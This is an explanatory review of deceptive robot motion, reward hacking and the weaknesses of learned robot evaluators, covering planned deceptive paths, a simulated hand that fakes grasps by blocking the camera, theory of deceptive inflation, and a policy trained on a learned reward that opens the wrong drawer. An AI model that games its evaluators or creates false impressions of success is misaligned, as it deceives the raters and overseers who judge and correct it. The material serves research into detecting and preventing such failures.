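*Deceptive legibility* is motion that leads an observer to infer that a robot has a goal it doesn't have, or has achieved something it hasn't. Researchers have deliberately planned such motion, and a simulated robot hand has learned it in training without anyone designing it.

### Planning a misleading path

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, designed motion that hides which of several objects a robot is reaching for. This work extended their *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014). One use is in games, where a robot that can feint makes a better opponent. They add that a robot that can calculate how misleading a motion is could also avoid misleading people by accident.

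They began by asking six members of the public to draw deceptive paths for a dot with two or three possible goals. In 67% of the main cases, people exaggerated a move towards the wrong goal before turning to the right one. In 14% they switched back and forth between goals, and in about 5% they kept the goal ambiguous until the end.

A robot can calculate deceptive paths by reversing the method for legible motion, so that the path lowers the probability an observer assigns to the true goal. If there are only two possible goals, the most deceptive path is the one that best conveys the wrong goal.

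Suppose the robot reaching for one of two cups now has the left one as its goal. The table gives the observer's average belief in the left cup over the start and the three later points, using the same observer model and cost as before.

| Path to the left cup | Position after a quarter, half and three quarters of the reach | Average belief in the left cup | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2.5, 5 and 7.5 cm left | 67% | 5 |
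| Exaggerated | 10, 15 and 15 cm right | 18% | 19.5 |
| Switching | 10 cm right, 10 cm left, 10 cm right | 40% | 30.5 |
| Ambiguous | in the middle throughout | 50% | 6.5 |

For the first three quarters of the reach, the exaggerated path matches the curved path that made the right cup clear in the earlier example. It then has to cut across to the left cup, which makes its cost almost four times that of the straight path. The ambiguous path has a much lower cost, but it only leaves the observer unsure which cup the robot will reach for.

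When Dragan and colleagues tested the three deceptive strategies on 313 people, the exaggerated path misled the most, as their model predicted. The ambiguous path came second and switching third. Many people who saw the ambiguous path were certain the robot was heading for one goal or the other, although it was moving straight down the middle. The model gives such motion a 50% chance for each goal, so it underestimates how readily people see a purpose.

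In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021) extended planned deception to settings where actions have uncertain results. They found that no path can mislead an observer who expects the robot to move very inefficiently, because nothing the robot does makes one goal seem more likely than another. Such an observer couldn't learn anything from legible motion either.

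### How people react to being misled

In another study, 234 people each watched the opening part of one path and guessed where the dot was going. The calculated path misled viewers well at the beginning and in the middle, but near the end 65% of them picked the right goal. The same method misled people who watched a real robot arm reach for one of two bottles. When the arm finally turned towards its true target, some viewers explained this away, for example by supposing it was adjusting its angle to pick up the other bottle.

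To find out how deception affects opinions of a robot, Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game against the arm. Players had to guess which bottle it would take and grab that bottle first. The arm moved predictably in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Afterwards, players rated it a better opponent (p < 0.001) and less trustworthy (p < 0.01). They also found it more engaging (p = 0.032), but this result was not significant after correcting for testing several ratings.

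The rating for intelligence rose by 0.75 on a seven-point scale, with p = 0.11. Dragan and colleagues call this increase significant in their discussion, but their test doesn't support that. The experiment also had no group that played a third honest round, so some of the changes may have come from playing longer or from losing.

Only seven of the 12 players thought the robot had misled them intentionally. Three of the others thought the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons, and two thought a programmer had scripted the motion. One player trusted the robot as much as before because it hadn't broken any rules. Others said they trusted it less, even though it had played fair, because they now knew it could trick them.

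Deception becomes less effective with repetition. In a study of 51 people over six rounds, the exaggerated path misled everyone who saw it in the first round, while the ambiguous path misled about 40%. By the last round, the ambiguous path was significantly more deceptive than the exaggerated one. If there are two goals and a robot always points to the wrong one, people can learn to choose the other.

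A third group faced a robot that sometimes told the truth. If a robot lies with probability p, believing it gives the right answer with probability 1 − p, and assuming the opposite gives the right answer with probability p. An observer who knows p will choose the better of these, so the robot's best plan is to lie half the time. In the study, this robot lied in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6, and misled people more often than either of the other two. It succeeded partly because the game was short. Someone who trusted the robot every time would be wrong in four of the six rounds, but should be wrong only half the time over many rounds.

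Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, found a similar decline in simulated grid worlds. Existing methods for planning deceptive paths stopped working once the observer, a neural network, trained on each completed run. Their planner kept working for longer because it predicted how the observer would learn. In both studies, the observer learned the true goal after every run. People who rate short clips without learning what really happened cannot improve this way.

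A robot may also have several observers who each see it from a different position. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) planned paths that are clear to some observers and unhelpful to others. In one simulation with two observers, a straight path had a legibility of 0.44 for each. A planned path scored 0.54 for the friendly observer and zero for the hostile one, because it stayed out of the hostile observer's sight. A robot could in principle make its intent clear to the person beside it while misleading whoever rates the video.

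### The hand that only appeared to grasp

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents in simulated robot tasks and Atari games from people's choices between pairs of clips. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and raters had to review only about 0.1% of an agent's behaviour, according to *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017).

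OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for raters to judge depth. OpenAI says this dealt with this particular problem, but gives no figures for how often the hand fooled people before or after the change.

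Trial and error could produce this trick without any plan. Early in training, a hand moves more or less at random and sometimes covers the object. If raters prefer those clips to ones with a visible gap, the reward model gives the movement a higher score, and training makes it more common.

Leike and colleagues report a different failure in the game Pong, where an agent hit the ball back and forth instead of trying to win points. This could happen when people stopped giving feedback too early, so that the reward model had to extrapolate to situations nobody had rated. More feedback should help with that problem, but it would not have helped much with the hand, because more raters looking through the same camera would probably have made the same mistake.

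### Why training can reward looking good

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a general theory of such failures. A rater sees only part of what happened in a run and forms a belief about the rest. The *apparent score* of the run is the average true score of everything the rater thinks may have happened. If the training program is built on the false assumption that raters saw everything, it learns the apparent score and trains the policy to maximise it, so the policy learns to look as good as possible.

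A run can look better or worse than it is:

overestimation error = max(0, apparent score − true score)

underestimation error = max(0, true score − apparent score)

Lang and colleagues average these errors over a policy's runs and compare the policy with a reference, usually the policy with the best true score. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference's and it looks better to the observer. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its true score are both lower than the reference's, meaning that it performs worse in order to make a good impression.

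As an example of deceptive inflation, suppose a robot's attempts to grasp an object succeed 70% of the time, a real grasp is worth 1 point, and raters can clearly see the result. The robot can instead cover the object with its empty hand, which makes raters 80% confident that it has grasped the object.

To illustrate overjustification, suppose a robot puts a cup away in a cupboard, which is worth 1 point. If it shuts the door, raters can't see the cup and are only 60% sure it is there. If it leaves the door open, they can see the cup, but someone might walk into the door, which carries a penalty of 0.2 points.

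| What the robot does | True score | Apparent score | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries a real grasp | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Covers the object with an empty hand | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Puts the cup away and shuts the door | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Puts the cup away and leaves the door open | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In each task, training on apparent scores leads to the worse choice. More suspicion among raters would make the fake grasp less likely but the open door more likely. If they thought a covering hand was holding the object less than 70% of the time, training would favour the real grasp. If they were more than 80% sure that the cup was in the closed cupboard, the robot would shut the door.

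The open door conveys the truth, and so does much legible motion that is somewhat less efficient. Legible motion is overjustification only if it lowers the true score. If a wider swing of the arm helps people work with the robot, the true score should include that benefit.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur under certain conditions:

- The same events always look the same to the raters, as with a fixed camera that adds no random noise.
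- Raters tend to prefer the run with the higher apparent score, following the same kind of formula as in the partial-return model.
- The program has unlimited comparisons and assumes that raters saw everything.
- The trained policy has the best apparent score but not the best true score, and the policy it is compared with has the best true score but not the best apparent score.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the average overestimation minus the average underestimation equals the apparent score minus the true score. The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this difference must be larger for the trained policy. That requires its average overestimation to be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its average underestimation to be lower, which is overjustification.

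The theorem doesn't imply that a limited view always causes trouble, since the policy that looks best may also be the best. Lang and colleagues give an example of a policy that looks better than it is but is still the best available, so overestimation alone doesn't show that training went wrong.

The theory also applies to outcome luck. In another of their examples, the policy cannot control how a run begins, but training on apparent scores can teach it to hide a bad start or to give up reward to reveal a good one. A robot that spills water through bad luck might learn to stand between the camera and the puddle instead of fetching a cloth.

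### Modelling what raters can see

The false grasp scored well because the program treated the raters' belief as fact. Suppose the program instead uses a model of the raters in which a covering hand makes them 80% sure of a grasp. Clips with a clear view show that raters value a real grasp at 1 and a miss at 0. If a simulator or touch sensor shows that the hand is empty, the program can then give it 0 points even when it covers the object, so training would favour the real grasp.

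This can fail if raters never get a clear view. Their score of 0.8 for a covering hand is consistent with values of 1 for a grasp and 0 for a miss:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

But it is equally consistent with 0.75 for a grasp and 1 for a miss, which would train the robot to miss:

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8

Lang and colleagues call this problem *ambiguity*, and no amount of feedback from the same view removes it.

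Lang and colleagues tested the approach on four small simulated problems about installing software, with artificial raters. Training that ignored the raters' limited view led to the wrong choice in all four. Training that took it into account led to the best choice in three, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. The program was also given the artificial raters' exact beliefs, whereas real people's beliefs are harder to know and vary from person to person. However, they prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned scores, provided there is no ambiguity.

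*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler method for cases where the raters understand everything they are shown. While the reward model learns from the raters' choices, it should be given only what they saw. Ordinary training may give it the full record of a run, so it learns to associate the raters' mistaken approval with events they never saw.

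For the robot hand, this would mean training the reward model on the front camera's view. But if the model then scored the policy from the same view, a hand covering the object would still earn 0.8. The hope is that the model learns what a good grasp looks like and can recognise one in better footage. The proposal describes this as a theoretical possibility.

Raters could also wait to see what happens next. *RLHS* (2025) points out that Lang and colleagues consider only what a person gains during an interaction, not its later effects. A clip that continued until the robot tried to lift the object would show that its hand was empty, whatever the camera angle.

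In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that somebody has to specify the raters' beliefs by hand, and propose training a second model to search the full record for deception. They tested this on language models. It would help with a robot only if the record contained the missing information, such as touch readings or a side view.

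### Whether deception requires an intention

Lang and colleagues call fake success deceptive without claiming that the policy intends anything. They use a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and acknowledge that other researchers include intention in theirs.

Halpern's test of intention is whether an agent would still have acted as it did if the act had made no difference to the outcome. This test distinguishes the two robots fairly well. Dragan and colleagues' planner calculates what the observer will believe, and it would choose a more efficient path if a detour had no effect on that belief. It therefore intends the false belief in Halpern's sense, even though people gave it that aim.

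The simulated hand probably doesn't pass the test. If somebody moved the camera to the side after training, and the policy had no information about the camera, the hand would go to the same place as before, where it would no longer mislead an observer. The false belief explains why training favoured the movement, but the policy doesn't adjust its movement to produce that belief. The case for intention would be much stronger if the hand followed the camera to a new blind spot. OpenAI's account doesn't mention such a test.

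*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a comparable test in which researchers gave language models different beliefs about whether their grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. An early version of one model behaved much the same under either belief, but a version with more training was much more willing to break promises and falsify reports when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. This is evidence that the later version's dishonesty depended on what it expected to be rewarded, though a model can seek reward without aiming to deceive anyone.

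We can call a robot's behaviour deceptive without settling whether the robot has intentions, because raters give the wrong score either way. But intention matters when engineers try to fix the problem. If a policy has only learned one misleading movement, a better camera angle may be enough to stop it from misleading raters, at least until it learns another during further training. A planner that models its observers, however, can look for a new way to mislead them as soon as the camera moves.

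## What learned evaluators credit in robot videos

Reward models can score thousands of robot videos cheaply, but they learn from examples what good behaviour looks like, and most of the available examples show robots succeeding. In recent tests, the best models were fairly good at identifying completed runs but missed most of the moments when a robot moved further from completing the task.

### Five kinds of score

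Liang and colleagues sort the 114 methods they reviewed into five families, according to what the score means. Suppose a robot has to put a plastic cup on a shelf. It succeeds, then knocks the cup back onto the table with its elbow. A correct score would respond differently in each family:

| Family | What the score means | Correct response when the cup falls | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether the task is done, or will fail | Changes from done to not done | 12 |
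| Absolute progress | How far along the task is | Drops | 29 |
| Relative | Which of two moments, actions or runs is better | Prefers the moment before the fall | 23 |
| Temporal value | How much time is left, or how much reward to expect | Time left rises, but expected reward may barely change if the robot usually recovers | 26 |
| Hybrid | Several of these at once | Each output responds in its own way | 24 |

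*FLORA* (2026) describes Flora-Rewarder, a model that includes an outcome grader. Like the models in *RoboReward*, the grader rates a complete video from 1 to 5. In one training example, the robot had to slide a pink block a short distance but only nudged it, and the correct grade was 2.

Expected reward comes closest to a process score, because a model could in principle rate robot B's route above robot A's before either set out. To train such a model, engineers often label every moment of a recorded run with the run's final result. With only one run on each route, the model would learn to rate A's route higher, so it needs many runs to average out the luck.

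### How later frames earn higher scores

A progress model needs a target score for every frame, and labelling frames by hand is slow. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, describe a common shortcut, which is to assume that later moments in a successful demonstration are closer to completion. A model called ReWiND uses a simple version:

target score = frame number / total number of frames

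In a 20-second video of a robot putting a cup on a shelf, the target is 0.25 after 5 seconds and 0.75 after 15. If the robot waits between seconds 5 and 10, the target still rises from 0.25 to 0.50.

A network can match these targets by using anything that tends to appear late in a successful video, such as a hand near the shelf, an open gripper or a large number of earlier frames, all of which a failed run can also have.

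ReWiND tries to stop its model from judging progress by a frame's position in the video. It hides most of the information about that position and trains the model to give low scores to rewound videos. But some failures, such as a cup slipping out of a gripper, don't look like a lift played backwards.

*RoboReward* creates failures from successful videos in two other ways. One keeps the video and changes the instruction, so the robot appears to have done the wrong task. The other cuts the video short, so the task looks unfinished. Neither adds footage of a collision or a dropped object.

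Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, made footage of failures in a simulator by making robots collide with things, miss their grasp or drop what they were carrying. The target score rises until the failure and then falls. On a scale from 0 to 1, their model's average error was 0.081, compared with 0.230 to 0.366 for three earlier robot reward models. That comparison favours their model, because the test videos came from the same dataset as its training videos. On the test videos from DROID, a collection of robot recordings, its error was 0.259, about half that of the others.

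*Value-order correlation*, a popular test of progress models, has the same weakness as the training shortcut. It measures how closely a model's scores follow the order of frames in successful videos. Liang and colleagues calculated it for a rule that uses only elapsed time and ignores the video. The rule scored a perfect 1.000, higher than any real evaluator.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test, which plays a successful video forwards and then backwards. The score should rise and then fall if the model tracks task progress, but it will keep rising if the model tracks elapsed time.

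### Runs that only look successful

Liang and colleagues' 1,117 labelled videos, which show real robots attempting 52 tasks, form a benchmark called RRM-Bench-1K. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the mistakes arose naturally. Annotators marked when the robot achieved, failed or undid each part of a task, and a program turned these marks into a score for the state of the task over time. The benchmark concentrates on four situations in which a run can mislead an evaluator:

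- **Motion without effect:** the robot makes wiping movements with an empty gripper.
- **Broken constraint:** the robot puts a product in the wrong basket.
- **Achievement later lost:** the robot puts a book on a shelf, then knocks the shelf over.
- **Decisive view missing:** the camera faces the front of a drawer and doesn't show what the robot put inside.

The researchers tested 27 evaluators. Nineteen were specialised robot models, seven were general vision-language models, and one was a decision model called Jev 1.14, which gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The table shows five of them, all using a single camera:

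| Evaluator | Picked the most complete run | Scored a failed run like a success | F1 for setbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 6% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 9% | 0.22 |
| Jev 1.14 | 75% | 12% | 0.26 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 75% | 3% | 0.25 |
| TOPReward | 38% | 56% | 0.18 |

The first column of results covers 28 tasks in which some runs got further than others. It shows how often the run with the highest final score was also the most complete, which would happen 44% of the time by chance. The second column covers 34 failed runs in which the robot moved but had no effect, or broke a constraint. It shows the share that scored at least as high as a typical completed run of the same task. Flora-Rewarder's 3% is one run out of 34.

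Final scores are also useful for filtering. When the researchers kept only the top tenth of runs as ranked by Robometer, a specialised model, all of them were completed, compared with 47% expected in a random selection.

The last column is about *setbacks*, steps of one second in which the state of the task got worse. Precision is the share of reported setbacks that were real, and recall is the share of real setbacks that the evaluator reported. F1 combines them:

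F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-6.1 Sol: 2 × 0.736 × 0.244 / (0.736 + 0.244) ≈ 0.37

When GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, reported a setback, it was correct about three-quarters of the time, but it missed about three-quarters of all setbacks. This was the best single-camera result. About one in ten of the scored steps was a setback, so an evaluator that reported a setback at every step would get an F1 of 0.18. Five of the 18 specialised evaluators tested with one camera scored lower.

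More cameras helped. On 205 clips with three synchronised views, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.51 when it compared consecutive moments.

The low figures partly reflect how the researchers defined a setback. Their program gives provisional credit while a robot is attempting something, then removes it if the attempt fails. These removals make up half of the setbacks. The benchmark counts an unchanged score as a miss, so an evaluator that gives no credit until the robot succeeds would miss all of them.

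Evaluators also missed clearer mistakes. In 54 setbacks, a robot put something in the wrong place. The general models caught at most 6% of these when they scored whole videos, and no specialised evaluator caught more than half. Such a placement looks like progress unless the evaluator checks it against the instruction.

Robometer caught 55% of the 66 setbacks in which a robot lost something it had achieved, and RoboReward caught none, but all 66 came from seven runs. RoboReward was still one of the best models for filtering finished runs, so an evaluator can be useful for choosing training videos even if it misses setbacks such as a fallen shelf.

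Wrong-object failures can also earn high scores. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that had to put an onion in a pot but placed an egg on the pot. The two RoboReward models graded the run 4 and 5 out of 5. Some people who watched a robot arm throw away a thermos made a similar mistake, reporting that it had moved the bottle. In a drawer task described in *CriticHack* (2026), Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.61 and successes 0.64, so a policy trained on that score would gain little reward by choosing the right drawer.

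### When the camera misses the answer

In one of the benchmark's videos, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave the run a final score of 1.00 from the front camera, which showed every step, and 0.04 from the wrist camera, which didn't show the placement. A low score is reasonable when no success is visible, but somebody using the wrist camera to filter runs would throw away a good one, with no sign that the view had caused the low score.

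Liang and colleagues showed evaluators 22 videos in which nothing relevant was visible and asked them to compare consecutive moments. Six of the seven general models reported progress in 55% to 99% of the steps. Reporting that they couldn't tell would have been more useful, but none of the interfaces tested allowed this.

That result reflects the question more than the models, because the prompt required an answer of "closer" or "further" and told the models to guess if the evidence was ambiguous. When the same general models scored whole videos, their scores hardly changed during these 22. This was sensible, but the benchmark counted it as an error because the robot was making progress out of view. We therefore don't know how often these models would decline to judge if they could.

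A middle score can't replace an abstention, because 50% might mean either that the task is half finished or that the video doesn't show how much is finished. Without the option to abstain, an evaluator has to guess what the camera missed, much like the raters in Lang and colleagues' theory. Researchers who add this option will also need to check that evaluators don't overuse it, since a model can avoid every error by always abstaining.

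A second camera can sometimes resolve what one view leaves unclear. Five specialised evaluators did better with three views, one of them obstructed, than with a single clear view. However, four of the five were versions of one model, Robo-Dopamine, which is designed to take three different images and received the same image three times in the single-camera test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using the model as intended.

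### Comparison with human ratings

Tian and colleagues compared three reward models with people's ratings of real robots. The ratings came from RoboArena, a project that tests robot policies at many sites. A human evaluator scored each run from 0 to 100. For each pair of runs of the same task with different human scores, the researchers checked whether each model ranked the two runs in the same order as the human scores. Random guessing would match the human order half the time.

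The models were ReWiND, a version of Robo-Dopamine, and GVL, which prompts a general vision-language model (here GPT-5) to score shuffled frames. They agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for pick-and-place tasks. Agreement fell to roughly between 60% and 65% for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools.

Those last figures are less certain, because only 47 of the 723 tasks involved tools, compared with 427 for pick-and-place. The method may also understate how well the models did. To rank runs, the researchers added up the scores for every frame, which can favour a slow run:

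quick success: 25 + 50 + 75 + 100 = 250

slow failure: 25 + 50 + 50 + 50 + 50 + 50 = 275

If the two videos had different numbers of scored frames, adding up the frame scores could cause some disagreements even if each score was reasonable. The human ratings may also include outcome bias, because people knew how each run had ended when they rated it.

Individual videos show more directly that the models over-reward bad behaviour. In one from the researchers' own laboratory, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid struck the bowl, but the scores from all three models kept rising. In a RoboArena video, a robot spilled nuts while pouring them onto a plate, and the scores from ReWiND and GVL kept rising.

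A progress score doesn't have to reflect every kind of harm, since a robot can damage something and still be closer to finishing. But the instruction about the lid explicitly ruled out a collision, so a model that followed it should have lowered its score. If models can miss a visible collision, they are even less likely to detect a risky route on which nothing went wrong.

Tian and colleagues argue that reward models need to see more bad behaviour. They tested this by adding examples to GVL's prompt, without retraining it:

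| Added to the prompt | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions of failures | Little or none |
| Descriptions and images of real failures | About 8% better on simple tasks |
| Descriptions, images and a score for each frame | About 10% better, even on pouring and tool use |

These runs had no frame-by-frame scores, so the researchers had GVL score each pair ten times and kept scores that matched the human preference. They then used the worse run's scores as the example. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the improvement may be smaller on a task with no recorded failures.

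One objection is that the models need better sensors instead, because a camera can't measure force or touch. Tian and colleagues reply that people can judge these runs without such measurements. This is a good answer for the lid and the bowl, where the collision is visible, but not for the bottle opener in the closed drawer.

Another suggestion is that models report their uncertainty. That would help, but Tian and colleagues point out that it is very hard to estimate how often a model wrongly approves a failure when the data contains only successes.

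### Judging a run before it ends

An evaluator that has seen only the first part of a video can describe what has happened so far and forecast what will happen next. It can observe that a cup is tilting, but whether the cup will spill depends on what the robot's policy usually does with a tilting cup.

SAFE, a failure monitor described by Liang and colleagues, forecasts failures using a small network that reads the policy's internal signals instead of the video. The network learns from successful and failed rollouts and produces a failure score that changes during the run. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this score passes a threshold, which engineers set using successful runs. Internal signals can give a warning before anything looks wrong, but they differ between policies, so engineers must retrain the monitor for each one.

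Suppose that engineers choose a threshold that 5% of successful runs would pass. If future runs are similar, about 5% of successes will trigger a false alarm. This doesn't determine how many failures the monitor will catch. If it catches 60% of them, the share of alarms that come before a real failure is:

policy that fails 10% of the time: (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 57%

policy that fails 1% of the time: (0.01 × 0.60) / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 11%

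With the better policy, eight or nine alarms out of ten would stop a run that was going to succeed. That may be acceptable if a failure would scald a child and stopping only delays a cup of tea. Stopping a real robot also makes the monitor hard to check, because nobody finds out whether the run would have failed. During tests, engineers can use cold water, let the robot continue after an alarm, and record which alarms were correct.

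Flora-Rewarder's prompt describes the video as complete, and Liang and colleagues gave the grader one prefix after another as if each were a whole run. An outcome grader used this way measures how well the robot would have done if it had stopped at the end of the prefix. A robot about to place a cup safely can therefore deserve the same grade as one about to drop it.

Grades can also be too coarse to reflect changes during a run. RoboReward has only five grades, and its score stayed the same in 73% of the steps in which the task's state changed.

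A single frame often isn't enough to establish even the current state of a task. If a robot has to press a button three times, the scene may look the same after each press, so the evaluator needs the earlier frames to count them. Liu and colleagues include repeated actions like this in RoboValue.

### Changing only the ending

Some evaluators receive the whole video before they score any of it. GVL does, and so did the general models when Liang and colleagues asked them to score whole videos. These evaluators could in principle show outcome bias by giving the same first ten seconds a lower score if a cup spills in the eleventh. An evaluator that scores each prefix of the video separately can't do this, because it scores the first ten seconds without receiving the rest.

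A direct test would show an evaluator two videos that are identical until the last few seconds, then compare its scores for the shared part. No published study appears to have run this test on robot reward models.

RoboValue comes closest, with groups of runs that begin with the same kind of mistake. In each group, the robot carries on in one run, fixes the mistake in another, and tries but fails to fix it in a third. The benchmark checks whether the evaluator's score moves in the right direction at each stage. Liu and colleagues found that even models that track progress well struggle to recognise a successful recovery. However, they don't compare the scores given to the openings, and the openings aren't identical because a person operated the robot separately for each run.

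Researchers could use a simulator to test whether a video's ending changes the score a model gives its opening. They could save the simulation just before a robot carrying a cup of water reaches a wet patch, then rerun it from there with different chance events until they had two videos of equal length, one with a spill and one without. They would need to score each video several times, because a model can give the same video different scores. If the shared opening averaged 0.60 in the video without a spill and 0.45 in the one with a spill, and repeated scores of the same video differed by only 0.02, the ending would explain most of the gap.

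Some gaps would be justified. If the robot's hand hides an object at the start of the video, a later drop is evidence that the grip was poor. To isolate outcome bias, researchers could copy the surgery experiment. The prompt would state that the route carries a 10% risk of a spill and that a safer one was available, then ask the evaluator to rate the choice. An evaluator that still rated the choice higher when nothing spilled would be making the same error as the students.

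## A policy trained on a learned reward that opens the wrong drawer

A reward model can score recorded videos accurately and still be a poor training signal, because training changes how often each kind of run occurs. *CriticHack* measures this for a robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. After the researchers trained the arm's policy to earn higher scores from the reward model Robometer, the arm opened the middle drawer more often, but it also opened the drawer above more often.

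### Two outcomes that rose together

The policy had learned from demonstrations. The researchers ran it 512 times in a physics simulator, and it succeeded in 17.2% of runs, leaving the middle drawer at least 54 millimetres open. In another 14.1%, classed as wrong-object failures, it didn't open the middle drawer that far but pulled the upper drawer, which starts partly open, more than 20 millimetres further. Most of the other runs achieved very little.

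In each training run, the policy made 5,040 attempts. Robometer received eight frames of each attempt and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and its estimated probability of success became the reward. For comparison, the researchers trained the same policy on true task completion, which the simulator calculated from how far the middle drawer had opened. They also tried a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, and the training recipe that Robometer's developers had published.

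| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last figure has a margin of error of 3.6 points, so rewarding true completion caused no clear rise in wrong-object failures. The gap between Robometer and true completion is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008), and it remained when the researchers repeated the comparison with three more training runs for each reward.

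A laboratory that tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement. Whether the policy really improved depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. If a success is worth 1 point, a wrong-object failure costs c points and any other failure costs nothing, training on Robometer changed the policy's average value by:

0.102 − 0.109 × c

This is negative if c is more than about 0.94, so the training probably helped for a drawer of socks but probably did harm for a cabinet of medicines.

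In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had already reported this kind of fault in the other model, RoboReward, which often gave top marks to a robot that picked up the wrong object and so reinforced the mistake. They trained Robometer partly on videos paired with the instruction for a different task, with a target of zero progress. In their own test on a real robot, training with Robometer raised success from 20% to 85%, while training with RoboReward reached 55%. Robometer may well be the better model for many tasks, but it still showed this kind of fault on the drawers.

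The published recipe has the same weakness. It subtracts a point for every step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the run when the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer runs, this threshold ended 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also ended the wrong-object failures sooner, so they lost fewer points.

### On a physical robot

The researchers then ran the policies on a real arm and cabinet, without further training. The initial policy got 120 trials, while three policies trained on Robometer and three trained on true completion got 40 trials each.

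Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% for the initial policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion. Each Robometer policy opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of 40 trials, and each completion policy in 3 to 5. The failure rates after training on the two rewards differ by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25.

Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion. The Robometer increase could be due to chance, since its interval runs from about −2 to 16 points. The real-robot evidence is therefore stronger for the harm than for the benefit.

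### Why both outcomes grow

Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. With the usual form of this penalty, the best policy has a simple description. Take every run that the initial policy might produce, multiply its probability by an exponential of its reward, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

new probability = old probability × e^(reward / β) / total

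The number β sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the policy move further.

Here is an invented example with β = 0.5, in which every run with the same outcome gets the same reward:

| Outcome | Old probability | Reward | e^(reward / 0.5) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 34% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
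| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

The products add up to 2.50, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Wrong-object failures become much more common, even though each scores lower than every success, because they score far higher than the other failures and replace them. If they had scored 0.20 like the other failures, they would have fallen to 10%.

When training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all runs, which is 0.38 in this example. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, identified the same condition for flattery by chatbots. Robometer's actual average rewards for the initial drawer policy were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all runs, so the condition implies that both outcomes will become more common.

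When training changes the policy a lot, the highest scores matter most. Suppose wrong-object failures in the example scored 0.85, slightly more than successes. With β = 0.1, success would reach 42%. With β = 0.05, it would fall back to 31%, and wrong-object failures would make up the other 69%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that a few unusually high scores can also reverse the direction of the change, so average scores become a less reliable guide as training gets stronger.

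Success fell in a simpler version of the drawer experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise to feed the policy. In one run with the reward model Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, while successes dropped from 12 to 4. But in six similar runs with LIV, a reward model that compares the final picture with the instruction, wrong-object failures did not clearly increase.

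The formula only approximates the main experiment, because the training procedure limited the size of each update instead of applying this exact penalty, and it could produce behaviour that the initial policy had never shown. To test the formula, the researchers reweighted the 512 initial runs until the average reward had risen by as much as it did in training. For Robometer, this predicts an increase of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over eight training runs were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula therefore correctly predicted that both would rise, but it underestimated the rise in wrong-object failures.

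### How good accuracy hides the fault

A common measure of accuracy is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. On the initial policy's runs, Robometer got 0.850 overall, but only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of failures of each kind. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 did not:

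(72 / 424) × 0.539 + (352 / 424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

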